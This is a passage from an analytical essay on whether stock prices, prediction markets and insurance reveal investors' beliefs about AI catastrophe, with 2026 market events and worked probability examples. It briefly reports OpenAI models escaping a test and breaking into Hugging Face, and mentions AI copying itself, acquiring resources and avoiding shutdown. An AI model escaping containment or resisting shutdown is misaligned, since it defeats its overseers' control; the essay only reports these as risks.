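None of these studies measured interest rates, though Slemrod suggested in 1982 that the nuclear threat might affect them, along with asset prices. Real rates were high in the early 1980s, when fear of war was high, but central banks were also fighting inflation, so this is weak evidence that fear raised rates. The studies make it more plausible that widespread fear of AI would reduce saving, but they don't show how far bond yields would move.

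### Why no market has a record on extinction

*The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), an economist's post on the blog Market Monetarist, points out that share prices barely reacted to the crisis and concludes that the market was "of course right", since the crisis ended without a war. It also suggests that investors might have known about the danger before Kennedy's government did, because shares had fallen more than 20% in the preceding months. This is hard to accept, because the fall began in December 1961, well before the Soviet Union shipped the missiles.

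The first idea has a more general flaw, which is that thirteen days without a war are weak evidence that investors had judged the odds correctly. Peace was 99% likely if the true chance of war was 1%, and still 67% likely if it was one in three, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely if the danger was small.

The flaw is worse with extinction. If investors in a hundred civilisations all ignored a 50% chance of dying out, about fifty civilisations would survive, and their economists could all write that the market was right to stay calm, while nobody would be left in the others to record the mistake. Any surviving observer would therefore find that people had survived every crisis in which markets stayed calm, whether investors were wise or oblivious.

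Milder forms of this bias affect ordinary financial history. Russia's new government repudiated the old regime's debts in 1918, and the country's stock exchange disappeared. Most long records of share prices come from countries where this didn't happen, so disasters look rarer and recoveries more dependable than they were for investors at the time.

### AI news in 2026

News about AI's dangers, and about rules to limit them, reached investors several times in 2026. The table lists the market moves that followed and other news that could have caused them.

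| Date | News | Price move | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Essay imagining mass job losses | S&P 500 down about 1% | New tariffs |
| 22 July | OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face | Not established | |
| 5 November | Democrats' election win makes AI rules likelier | Nasdaq down 5.56% | Expected changes to war and trade policy |
| 24 November | Laboratory staff fear their unreleased models | Anthropic down 5% to 6% | Fear of a bubble, upheaval at Nvidia |
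| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a law to slow AI | Anthropic up more than 15% | Technology rebound, encryption rumour |
| 3 December | US agencies report weak cryptography | Bitcoin down 13% | Weeks of earlier falls |

The February essay, by the investment research firm Citrini, was a fictional history in which AI replaces so many office workers by 2028 that unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall by more than a third. Some companies named in it, including American Express and the delivery firm DoorDash, fell several times as much as the index on the next trading day. The essay contained hardly any new facts, so if it moved those shares, it did so by changing what investors expected other investors to worry about. The fall is also no evidence about extinction or loss of human control, because the essay described a disaster that shareholders would survive.

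### What the midterms did to AI shares

The market's clearest reaction of the year was to the prospect of regulation. Two days after the November elections, the Nasdaq had its worst day in nineteen months. *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (Reuters, 2026) and *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) both attribute the fall to worry that the winners would slow the construction of data centres. The governor-elect of Texas had promised to halt new data centres in her state, and Democrats in Congress wanted to require independent testing of AI systems and protect consumers from higher electricity bills.

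Share prices in other industries also moved in line with expected policy. ABC News' *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies* (2026) reports that four big defence companies fell between 4% and 12% on hopes for an end to the war with Iran, while hospital shares rose on hopes of more public funding. Within the AI industry, Nvidia and other suppliers swung wildly, but companies that pay for data centres, such as Amazon, fared better. If construction halted, the suppliers would lose orders, while Amazon would at least save some money. Investors who had suddenly become more afraid of AI itself would have had little obvious reason to treat the two groups differently.

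The earlier model of an AI share started with a 10% hazard and a 20% chance of mitigation that costs 40% of profits. For the share to fall 5.56% relative to a bond, the chance of mitigation would have to rise to 32%, or the hazard alone to 52%. An election could plausibly raise the chance of mitigation that much, but investors learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous AI is. These figures are only illustrative, because the Nasdaq contains many companies with little connection to AI.

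This is good evidence that AI shares respond to opinion about countermeasures, with two reservations. The rout came on Thursday, two days after the vote, which is slow for such closely watched news. And most of the rules that worried investors were about electricity, water and noise. A halt to construction in Texas might slow AI development a little, but investors who feared one weren't necessarily predicting a reduction in catastrophic risk.

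The reaction on 30 November seems to contradict the pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to slow the most advanced AI and disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15%, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits on advanced AI* (2026). The encryption rumour already mentioned, or a recovery from the previous week's losses, probably explains much more of the gain than Amodei's essay does. Investors may have thought that the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. But even if mitigation would raise the company's profits by 20%, the chance of mitigation would have to jump from 20% to about 90% in a day to explain a gain that far ahead of the index, and one chief executive's essay can't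 have changed it that much.

### Warnings from the laboratories

SiliconANGLE's report that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, appeared at 6:23 p.m. in New York on 21 July, after the stock market closed. *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes the sort of concrete incident that Cowen expects investors to notice. It isn't established whether they did. A reaction would have been hard to find because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares. An investor who wanted to bet on the consequences would have had to trade shares in a company such as Microsoft or Nvidia, whose price depends on many other things.

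At 5:45 a.m. on 24 November, the week after Anthropic went public at $83 a share, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. Within an hour and a half, Anthropic's shares were trading below $83 (Reuters, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). They fell to $75.61 during the day and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

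The timing fits a reaction to the Axios report, but little else does. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks fall* (2026) attributes the falls to doubts about whether data centres will ever pay for themselves, high interest rates and the risk of regulation, and doesn't mention the report. Nvidia fell 6.6% that morning, after rising 31.5% the day before on the return of its chief executive. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 9%. Neither company trains the models that the staff were worried about. Most American shares rose. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause of Anthropic's fall "was not immediately clear".

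AI shares dropped again the next morning, but by then investors also had new inflation figures and tariff proposals to consider, as Betz (2026) reports in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*. So we can't isolate the effect of the Axios report on either day. Even a clear fall would have been ambiguous, because Anthropic loses sales if it can't release its best models, and shareholders would care about that whether or not they believed the models could kill anyone.

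Investors may also have considered the warning old news, since Anthropic's own prospectus had disclosed that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company was nevertheless worth over $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading. The model of an AI share predicts much the same price whether or not investors believe the warning, as long as those who believe it have sudden extinction in mind, so the valuation isn't proof that they disbelieve it.

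### Bitcoin and the weak cryptography

Digital signatures prove who owns Bitcoin, so anyone who could forge them could spend other people's coins. On 2 December three American security agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. In their statement, the agencies named no algorithm or currency and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Stone, 2026, *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*).

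The next day Bitcoin fell about 13%, to as low as $50,926. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes a research head at the investment firm CoinShares, who attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security. By early Saturday the price was below $41,000, roughly half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

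By those figures, Bitcoin was worth about $82,000 in early November and a little under $60,000 just before the fall of 3 December. More than half of the month's dollar loss came before investors reacted to the agencies' statement. Some of the earlier selling may have been a response to the same danger, since rumours that an AI had broken a common form of encryption were already circulating. But Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, counts the decline from early September, and nothing suggests that cryptography explains all of it.

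The 13% fall can't be read as a probability either. If breaking Bitcoin's signatures were certain to make it worthless, and nothing else had changed, a 13% fall would mean investors thought a break was about 13 percentage points more likely. However, many traders buy Bitcoin with borrowed money, and brokers sell their coins when the price drops too far. These forced sales came to more than $2.2 billion across cryptocurrencies in 24 hours, which would have pushed prices down even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

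Still, this is the strongest case from 2026 of a price following an AI-related hazard directly. The feared event would destroy the asset but leave its owners alive to bear the loss, and they would benefit from better countermeasures. Standard Chartered halved its forecast of Bitcoin's price at the end of 2027 to $100,000, warning that Bitcoin's decentralised governance could slow the move to safer encryption. The bank's reasoning matches the earlier model of a survivable disaster, in which effective mitigation can raise the price. By contrast, investors mostly treated the prospect of countermeasures as bad news for an AI company's shares.

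### Concrete losses and diffuse warnings

Prices moved quickly when investors could name an asset that would lose value and expected to survive long enough to profit. This happened with Thiokol, companies in target cities, Nvidia and other data-centre suppliers after the midterms, and Bitcoin. Any reaction to the Axios report can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened that week. But a concrete, survivable loss isn't enough to make prices move promptly. Most bondholders in July 1914 and most shareholders in early February 2020 didn't see the danger, though they could have profited from seeing it.

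The pattern is also partly due to which days people examine. Reporters look for an explanation when a price has moved 5%, and rarely write about a warning after which prices didn't move. Historians have studied Challenger because investors seem to have identified the company responsible. Industrial accidents after which investors punished the wrong company would be less popular examples, and without counting them nobody can say how reliable the Challenger result is.

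Weak reactions are especially hard to interpret in a month like November 2026, when Wall Street had some of its sharpest swings in years (Choe 2026, *U.S. stocks rise again to trim their big loss for November*). Suppose Anthropic's shares typically moved 7% a day for reasons unrelated to safety, and an alarming report from inside a laboratory reduced their value by 3%. That fall would look like ordinary trading. An analyst would need about 22 such reports, on separate days, before the average fall could be clearly distinguished from ordinary price movements. Andrews and Farboodi averaged over 30 model releases for this reason. Nobody has yet assembled a comparable list of safety warnings.

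## What prediction contracts and insurance say about AI harm

Shares and bonds respond to so much other news that it is hard to find a warning about AI in their prices. The price of a contract that paid $1 if an AI accident killed a thousand people would depend on that one event, and the contract's owner would probably be alive to collect. Insurance against AI losses has the same advantages. But most AI contracts are about something other than harm, and AI insurance covers only losses far smaller than a catastrophe.

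### The contracts on offer in 2026

AI is a small part of what people bet on. Asterisk found that sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. In April 2026, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, the Polymarket contracts tagged as AI had attracted $2.29 million from about 6,250 traders.

Several contracts depend on what governments do. The site Orrery tracks three from Polymarket: *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* and *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?*. A fourth, Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, pays if a bill suspending approvals for new AI data centres becomes law anywhere in the United States.

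Other contracts depend on what companies do or announce. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) follows a Kalshi contract on whether a leading laboratory will pause its work for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* is a play-money version. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks a bet on a company announcement about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In October, 24/7 Wall St. reported two more Polymarket prices in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) and *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard* includes a Manifold question about extinction.

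| Event | Exchange | Price | Money | Date in 2026 | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory pauses AI work for safety before 2027 | Kalshi | 10% | $5,019 traded | 3 June | Mitigation |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October | Polymarket | 40% | Not reported | 10 October | Mitigation |
| A big technology company pauses or limits AI for safety before 2027 | Manifold | 25% | About 100 units of play money | May | Mitigation |
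| The US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 30% | $1,900 on offer | Mid-May | Mitigation |
| The US government removes access to another major model | Polymarket | 44% | $6,100 on offer | 4 July | Mitigation |
| The US government bans an open-source model | Polymarket | 17% | $1,700 on offer | 15 July | Mitigation |
| A data-centre moratorium becomes law before 2027 | Polymarket | 93% | $50,303 traded | May | Mitigation |
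| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 14% | $9,100 on offer | Mid-May | AI progress |
| The AI bubble bursts by the end of the year | Polymarket | 6% | Not reported | 10 October | Company values |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | Play money, 814 traders | June | Total risk |

None of the real-money contracts in the table pays out because AI has hurt someone. Seven of the ten concern mitigation, which can become more likely even if the hazard hasn't grown. The extinction question is about total risk, which depends on mitigation as well as the hazard, so a trader who expects governments to remove a large hazard should bet on "no".

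The 93% for a moratorium is less dramatic given the contract's terms, which require a law in only one state. Even that was less certain than it seemed. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. New York paused some state permits for up to a year, but it did so by an order, and the contract requires a bill.

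New contracts may come closer to measuring harm. In August, the trade publication PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com launched regulated contracts on AI's effects on people and businesses (announced in Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*).

### When a delay counts as a pause

In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a training delay that moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and guard its weights against theft. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from other work to projects that included alignment.

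Under *AIPAUSE*, the official terms of a Kalshi contract, "yes" pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. Someone holding "yes" can argue that Anthropic qualifies because it postponed training a model and gave safety as the reason, while someone holding "no" can answer that this wasn't a pause because the training hadn't started. The essay that gave this reason also calls "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

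Kalshi's terms rely on company statements and *The New York Times*, so the payout may depend on a journalist's choice of verb. Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* report, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, uses a different verb from Ortutay's. Longterm Wiki's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* records traders' earlier complaint that companies routinely delay models for safety without a formal pause.

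Other contracts have different criteria. The Manifold question in the table counts any concrete action by a company worth over $100 billion, such as halting training or delaying a product, if the company gives safety as its main reason. Anthropic's delay fits that fairly well. Another Manifold question, about a month-long pause in developing new capabilities, requires an agreement, so one company's delay wouldn't count. An earlier Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required a laboratory to stop all training above a certain size. It stood at 12% in May 2025. The 10%, 12% and 25% are estimates for three different events.

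Even an undisputed "yes" could provide little evidence about the hazard. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, so a trader who predicted it correctly would have understood Anthropic's management but perhaps known nothing new about its models.

### Why these prices are rough

The greatest problem is thin trading. In mid-May the orders waiting on the safety-bill contract came to about $1,900, and nobody had traded it for a day. Suppose a lobbyist knew that the bill's true chance was 20%, and half of the waiting money was there to buy "yes" at 30 cents. She could sell about 3,170 contracts at an expected profit of 10 cents each, or $317 in total, but she would have to tie up about $2,200 until the end of the year. Few experts would bother for that return, and an amateur with the same money could move the price a long way just to get a headline.

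Kalshi's terms let it scrutinise anyone with more than $25,000 in the pause contract, but this hardly matters because total trading in the contract is only $5,000. Traders had put more than sixty times that amount into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* by early November.

Traders in small markets have underestimated a real danger before. In 2021, Kalshi offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. According to Asterisk, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders saw a 3% chance that Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December, and it did. Asterisk concludes that the exchanges are useful for monitoring risks already in the news, but not for detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before it draws enough traders.

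The interest traders lose on their stakes is a smaller problem for contracts that end soon. At 4% a year, it could raise the mid-May price of the safety-bill contract by only about 2.4 cents.

Bettors also overpay for long shots. Some enjoy a cheap chance of a big win, and anyone who bets against them earns little, as with the contract on Christ's return. Le's figures imply that the side of a political contract priced at 30 cents a week before it ends wins only about 17% of the time. The contract on the safety bill was also priced at 30 cents, but it had seven months left, so the same correction may not apply. A contract on an AI disaster would also be a long shot, so this bias would make the danger look larger than traders believe it is.

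Trading costs make the price even less precise. The offers to buy and sell the contract on the open-source ban were 5 cents apart, on a price of 17 cents.

People inside AI laboratories know the most about a coming pause or a dangerous test result, but the exchanges don't want them to trade. *Why Kalshi Won't Pay Winners* (Rose, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading in March 2026, although their terms already prohibited it. The bans make betting fairer for everyone else, but they also keep out some of the little informed money in these markets.

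Play money removes the limits on stakes, but also most of bettors' reasons to be careful. It allows questions that no real-money exchange would list. One of Kendiukhov's questions is whether Eliezer Yudkowsky will say that he is more than 50% sure AI will kill everyone within a year. People who bet on "yes" could collect while still alive, but they would be forecasting Yudkowsky's opinion.

### If there is a pause, will it help?

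A government might care more about whether a pause would reduce the chance of disaster than about the chance itself. Robin Hanson proposed answering such questions with markets in conditional contracts, a system he called futarchy. One contract might pay $1 if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people by 2030, but only if the leading laboratories have paused before then. If they don't pause, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money. A second contract works the same way but applies only if the laboratories don't pause. The difference between the two prices looks like the effect of a pause.

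It may instead reflect what caused the pause. In this example, there is a 20% chance that alarming evidence about AI emerges. If it does, laboratories are much more likely to pause, and a disaster is also much more likely. A pause halves the chance of a disaster whether or not the evidence emerges.

| Evidence | Chance of this evidence | Chance of a pause | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance of disaster without one |
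|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

A pause happens with probability 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16%. Three-quarters of those pauses follow alarming evidence, so the first contract is worth

(0.12 × 15% + 0.04 × 1%) / 0.16 = 11.5 cents

Most futures without a pause had reassuring evidence, and the second contract is worth

(0.08 × 30% + 0.76 × 2%) / 0.84 = 4.7 cents

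A minister who compared the two prices would wrongly conclude that pausing more than doubles the danger. The traders priced the contracts correctly, because disasters are more common after pauses in this example, just as deaths are more common in hospitals than in hotels.

One remedy is to decide by coin toss whether the laboratories pause. The contracts would then be worth 3.8 and 7.6 cents, and the prices would reflect the true effect of a pause, but no government is likely to do this. Another remedy is to open the contracts only after the evidence is public. If the evidence is alarming, they would open at 15 and 30 cents. This works if traders know everything relevant that the decision-makers know. If officials had secret test results, their decision to pause would give traders new information about the danger, and the prices would no longer reflect only the effect of the pause.

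Traders also have little to gain from conditional contracts. Someone who finds a 3-cent mistake in the price of the first contract has an 84% chance of getting her money back with no profit, so she expects to earn about half a cent. Metaculus has tried conditional questions without money, and Asterisk reports that the people meant to use the answers haven't adopted them.

### Forecasts without trading

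Forecasters on Metaculus mostly compete for points and reputation, so they don't have to tie up savings for decades. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Metaculus users have estimated that if an AI catastrophe happens, the most likely years are 2027 to 2030 and the median date is between 2035 and 2037. They also gave a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster, if one occurred, would wipe out most of humanity.

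Rewarding forecasters with points doesn't solve the problem of extinction, since a forecaster who predicts it correctly won't be alive to benefit from her score. Metaculus users at one time put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.5%, while their answers to a separate series of questions implied a 3.5% chance of losing at least 95% of the population. Both figures could be right, because a disaster could kill 95% of people and still leave hundreds of millions alive, but nobody can check either figure against results.

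The Forecasting Research Institute tried another kind of reward in its 2022 existential-risk tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts, many of whom studied particular threats. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

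Participants earned rewards for accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. For more distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages effort even when nobody can check the answer. It works well if careful people tend to reach the same answer, but it can't penalise a mistake that all the forecasters share, and it gives no extra reward for an unusual insight.

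| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first two rows give each group's median forecast. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The third row is from the institute's 2025 review of how the early forecasts turned out. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had put the chance of the actual results at between 7% and 20%, and the experts at between 21% and 44%.

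The experts were therefore less wrong about AI's abilities, though both groups erred in the same direction. Across all subjects, the review found no clear difference in accuracy between them. The speed of progress doesn't settle the argument about danger either. The results should worry a superforecaster who expected little danger because she thought capable AI was far away. But she may instead have thought that people would keep control of AI whenever it came, and a mathematics medal is little evidence against that view.

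A follow-up study suggests that the second kind of disagreement matters more. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend weeks on each other's arguments. Both groups barely changed their estimates. The worried group ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The researchers then looked for questions answerable by 2030 that might bring the two sides together. The most useful was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

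If both sides of the debate over how dangerous AI is expect similar events until 2030, they have little to bet on before then, so more near-term contracts are unlikely to settle it.

### What insurers will cover

An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, and it can employ specialists to study one customer for weeks. Its premium covers the average loss it expects to pay, plus its costs and a charge for uncertainty. So in principle, AI premiums should be a better guide to harm than a prediction contract with $1,900 on offer.

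Some insurers would rather not set a price for AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, also prepared clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover from January 2026.

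An AI exclusion is evidence that an insurer fears many claims at once or can't estimate them, but it doesn't show that the insurer expects AI to cause large losses. Suppose 10,000 businesses each face a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because an AI system makes a mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault affects them together, the average is still $100 million a year, but about once in a hundred years the insurer must pay $10 billion. An insurer might cover the first group and refuse the second.

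Other companies do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools fail them or their customers, and another start-up, AIUC, planned policies of up to $50 million. Kalshi has also begun selling cover, but *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover* (Gouker, 2026) reports that it was available only for weather and concerts.

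Catastrophe bonds can raise larger sums. Investors lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it to the insurer if a specified disaster happens. In January 2023, the insurer Beazley issued a $45 million bond to help cover claims from a cyberattack if they exceeded $300 million. A bond for AI losses could work the same way. Its extra interest would be a continuously updated price for the risk of a disaster that investors expect to survive. Investors would demand more than the average loss, though, so an 8% yearly premium might correspond to a 3% chance of the disaster.

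Neither prediction contract prices nor insurance premiums account for the harm of extinction. Suppose an AI company buys a policy that pays up to $1 billion, and the yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole policy is 1%. The insurer expects to pay $10 million. Now add a 2% yearly chance that AI kills everyone. The insurer would pay nothing in that case, so its expected payment drops to $9.8 million. Because of the policy limit, the premium also doesn't reflect most of the difference between survivable disasters. The insurer pays $1 billion whether an accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage.

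In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that if an AI company causes a minor harm by taking a risk that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should also make it pay punitive damages for that risk. The law could require AI companies to carry insurance, and premiums would then rise with the chance of such an accident. But a court would have to decide how much catastrophic risk a given small accident represented.

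### From small harms to large ones

Scrooge McDuck proposes fitting a curve to observable AI harms to estimate how dangerous AI is. Plagues, wars and financial crises roughly follow a power law, in which events become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. The number of events that kill at least x people is then proportional to x^−α, and a smaller α means that huge disasters are less rare.

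Suppose an AI accident that kills at least 100 people happens once a year. If the same curve extends to all eight billion of us, an accident on that scale happens this often:

| α | Average time between events that kill everyone |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 235 years |
| 0.5 | 8,900 years |
| 1.0 | 80 million years |

The answer depends almost entirely on α, which is hard to measure. If the true α is 0.5, a standard estimate from twenty accidents would typically fall between about 0.28 and 0.72, which correspond to once in 170 years and once in 480,000 years, respectively. Accurate prices for twenty sizes of accident would help with the small end of the curve but would barely reduce this uncertainty.

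The frequency of small AI harms may not predict the frequency of large ones. An epidemic that kills a million people spreads in much the same way as one that kills a thousand, but a chatbot's bad medical advice has little in common with an AI that waits until it can't be stopped. Such an AI might cause few small accidents, in which case their absence would be falsely reassuring. Small harms can also make a large one less likely if they frighten governments into acting. The price of near-miss contracts might then rise while total risk falls.

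The tournament's forecasts suggest that a contract on a much smaller AI disaster would be more useful. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about one-sixth of their median for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts' was about one-quarter. The groups therefore roughly agreed about how often such a catastrophe would end in extinction, but the experts thought the catastrophe itself was nearly six times as likely. A contract on an AI disaster with thousands of deaths might divide them in the same way, and most of its buyers would survive to be paid.

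## How far a price should move a belief

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and she sees that markets are calm. How much this should reassure her depends mainly on w, the chance that prices reflect informed judgment of the danger, and c, the chance that informed markets would be calm even if the danger were high. Nobody has measured either, so the values below are illustrations.

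Take c to be 20%. Suppose also that informed markets would always be calm if the danger were low, and that uninformed markets would be calm either way. If the danger is high, the probability of calm is

0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w

If the danger is low, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − 0.8w. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio. If w = 1, her 10% falls to 2.2%. If w = 0.25, it falls only to 8.2%, and if w = 0, it stays at 10%.

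For other values of c the ratio is 1 − (1 − c)w, and her 10% becomes:

| Chance that informed markets stay calm despite high danger (c) | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% |

Most of the dispute is about which part of this table describes real markets. Cowen expects investors to notice what the pessimists have noticed, which puts his view near the top left. The critics' view that informed investors have too little money to set prices belongs further right. Yudkowsky's bond trader finds the case for doom plausible and still does nothing, so a market full of such traders would belong in the bottom row, however well informed they were.

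The right w also differs between markets. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that one investor with private information can sometimes move a price by betting heavily, but interest rates reflect the whole world's supply of capital. A few well-informed people could therefore set the price of a small contract but barely move bond yields.

A low w limits how reassuring calm markets can be. Even if informed markets never stayed calm when danger was high (c = 0), someone with w = 0.25 would lower their probability of high danger to no less than 7.7%.

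Anyone reassured by calm markets should also be alarmed by a panic. Suppose markets that are uninformed, or that face little danger, panic about AI 10% of the time for no good reason. With w = 0.25 and c = 20%, the probability of a panic is 27.5% if the danger is high and 10% if it is low. A panic would raise the woman's belief from 10% to 23%, while calm would still lower it to 8.2%. A critic who dismisses the calm by setting w at zero can't later cite a crash as proof that he was right.

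The starting figure of 10% is no more certain than the other figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates present speculation as measurement. A likelihood ratio avoids part of this problem, because people can apply it to whatever belief they already hold. With a ratio of 0.8, a belief of 50% falls to 44%, and one of 1% falls to 0.8%.

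### Four questions to ask of a price

Four questions help in choosing w and c for a particular price:

- Could the holder collect if the feared event happened?
- Does the likely date of the event fall within the contract's life?
- Is informed money present?
- Can an observer tell hazard and mitigation apart?

If a contract's holder couldn't collect, or the event would probably come after the contract expired, even informed traders would have little reason to react, so c is close to 1. If informed traders have no money in the market, w is close to zero. If an observer can't tell whether a price change reflects hazard or mitigation, the change might mean either more danger or less.

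The table applies these questions to three imaginary cases. The last row gives the effect on a belief of 10%, using assumptions explained below.

| | AI shares fall 15% as a strict law advances | An extinction contract doubles from 3% to 6% | A well-funded contract on a deadly but survivable AI incident doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder collect? | Yes, if she bet on a fall | No | Yes |
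| Is the date within the contract's life? | Shares don't expire | Perhaps, but it makes no difference | Yes, for an incident before it expires |
| Is informed money present? | Yes on the law's cost, little on the danger | Hardly any | Probably |
| Can an observer separate hazard from mitigation? | Partly, because the law is public | No | Not from this price alone |
| What does a 10% belief become? | 11.8% | 10.9% | 16.2% for the incident, 11.2% for extinction |

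### AI shares fall as a strict law advances

In the earlier model of an AI share, a 15% fall relative to a bond could mean that total risk has fallen or risen. The chance of mitigation could have risen from 20% to 53%, which would cut total risk from 8% to 4.7%. Or the hazard of sudden extinction could have risen from 10% to 80% with no change in the chance of mitigation, which would raise total risk to 64%.

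A law that advanced the same day makes the first explanation much more plausible. Lawmakers may still know something that the public doesn't. If they are 1.2 times as likely to advance such a law when AI really would cause extinction unless stopped, the woman should raise her estimate of the hazard from 10% to 11.8%, but total risk would fall to about 5.5%. She could have raised her estimate of the hazard from the law alone, without looking at a share price.

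The rout of 5 November was similar. The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). One proposal that week went beyond data centres to address the catastrophe itself. 格隆汇's *超级AI禁令吓崩全球科技，一场选举打翻AI牛市* (2026), a Chinese account of the sell-off, describes a post from the day before the sell-off by the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wanted her party to begin the new Congress by pausing advanced AI and banning artificial superintelligence. Investors could infer from her post that a ban was slightly more likely, but it gave them no evidence about whether AI would kill anyone.

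### An extinction contract doubles

Nobody can collect on a bet that extinction will happen. If stakes earn nothing and bonds pay 4%, betting against extinction at 6 cents earns less than a bond whenever the contract has more than about 19 months to run. On a contract that long, nobody has a financial reason to correct a price of either 3 cents or 6 cents. Someone who took a rise from 3 cents to 6 cents at face value would still calculate that the odds of extinction had roughly doubled, and would raise a belief of 10% to 18.7%.

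Doubling the price could also take very little money. If traders are offering 10,000 contracts at prices spread evenly between 3 and 6 cents, one enthusiast can buy them all for $450.

The doubling may still be weak evidence of danger, because some buyers may be responding to real information. Suppose a contract like this doubles in 22% of years if the danger is high and in 20% if it is low. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and the woman's belief rises from 10% to 10.9%. She would learn more by finding out what the buyers had read.

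### A contract on a survivable incident doubles

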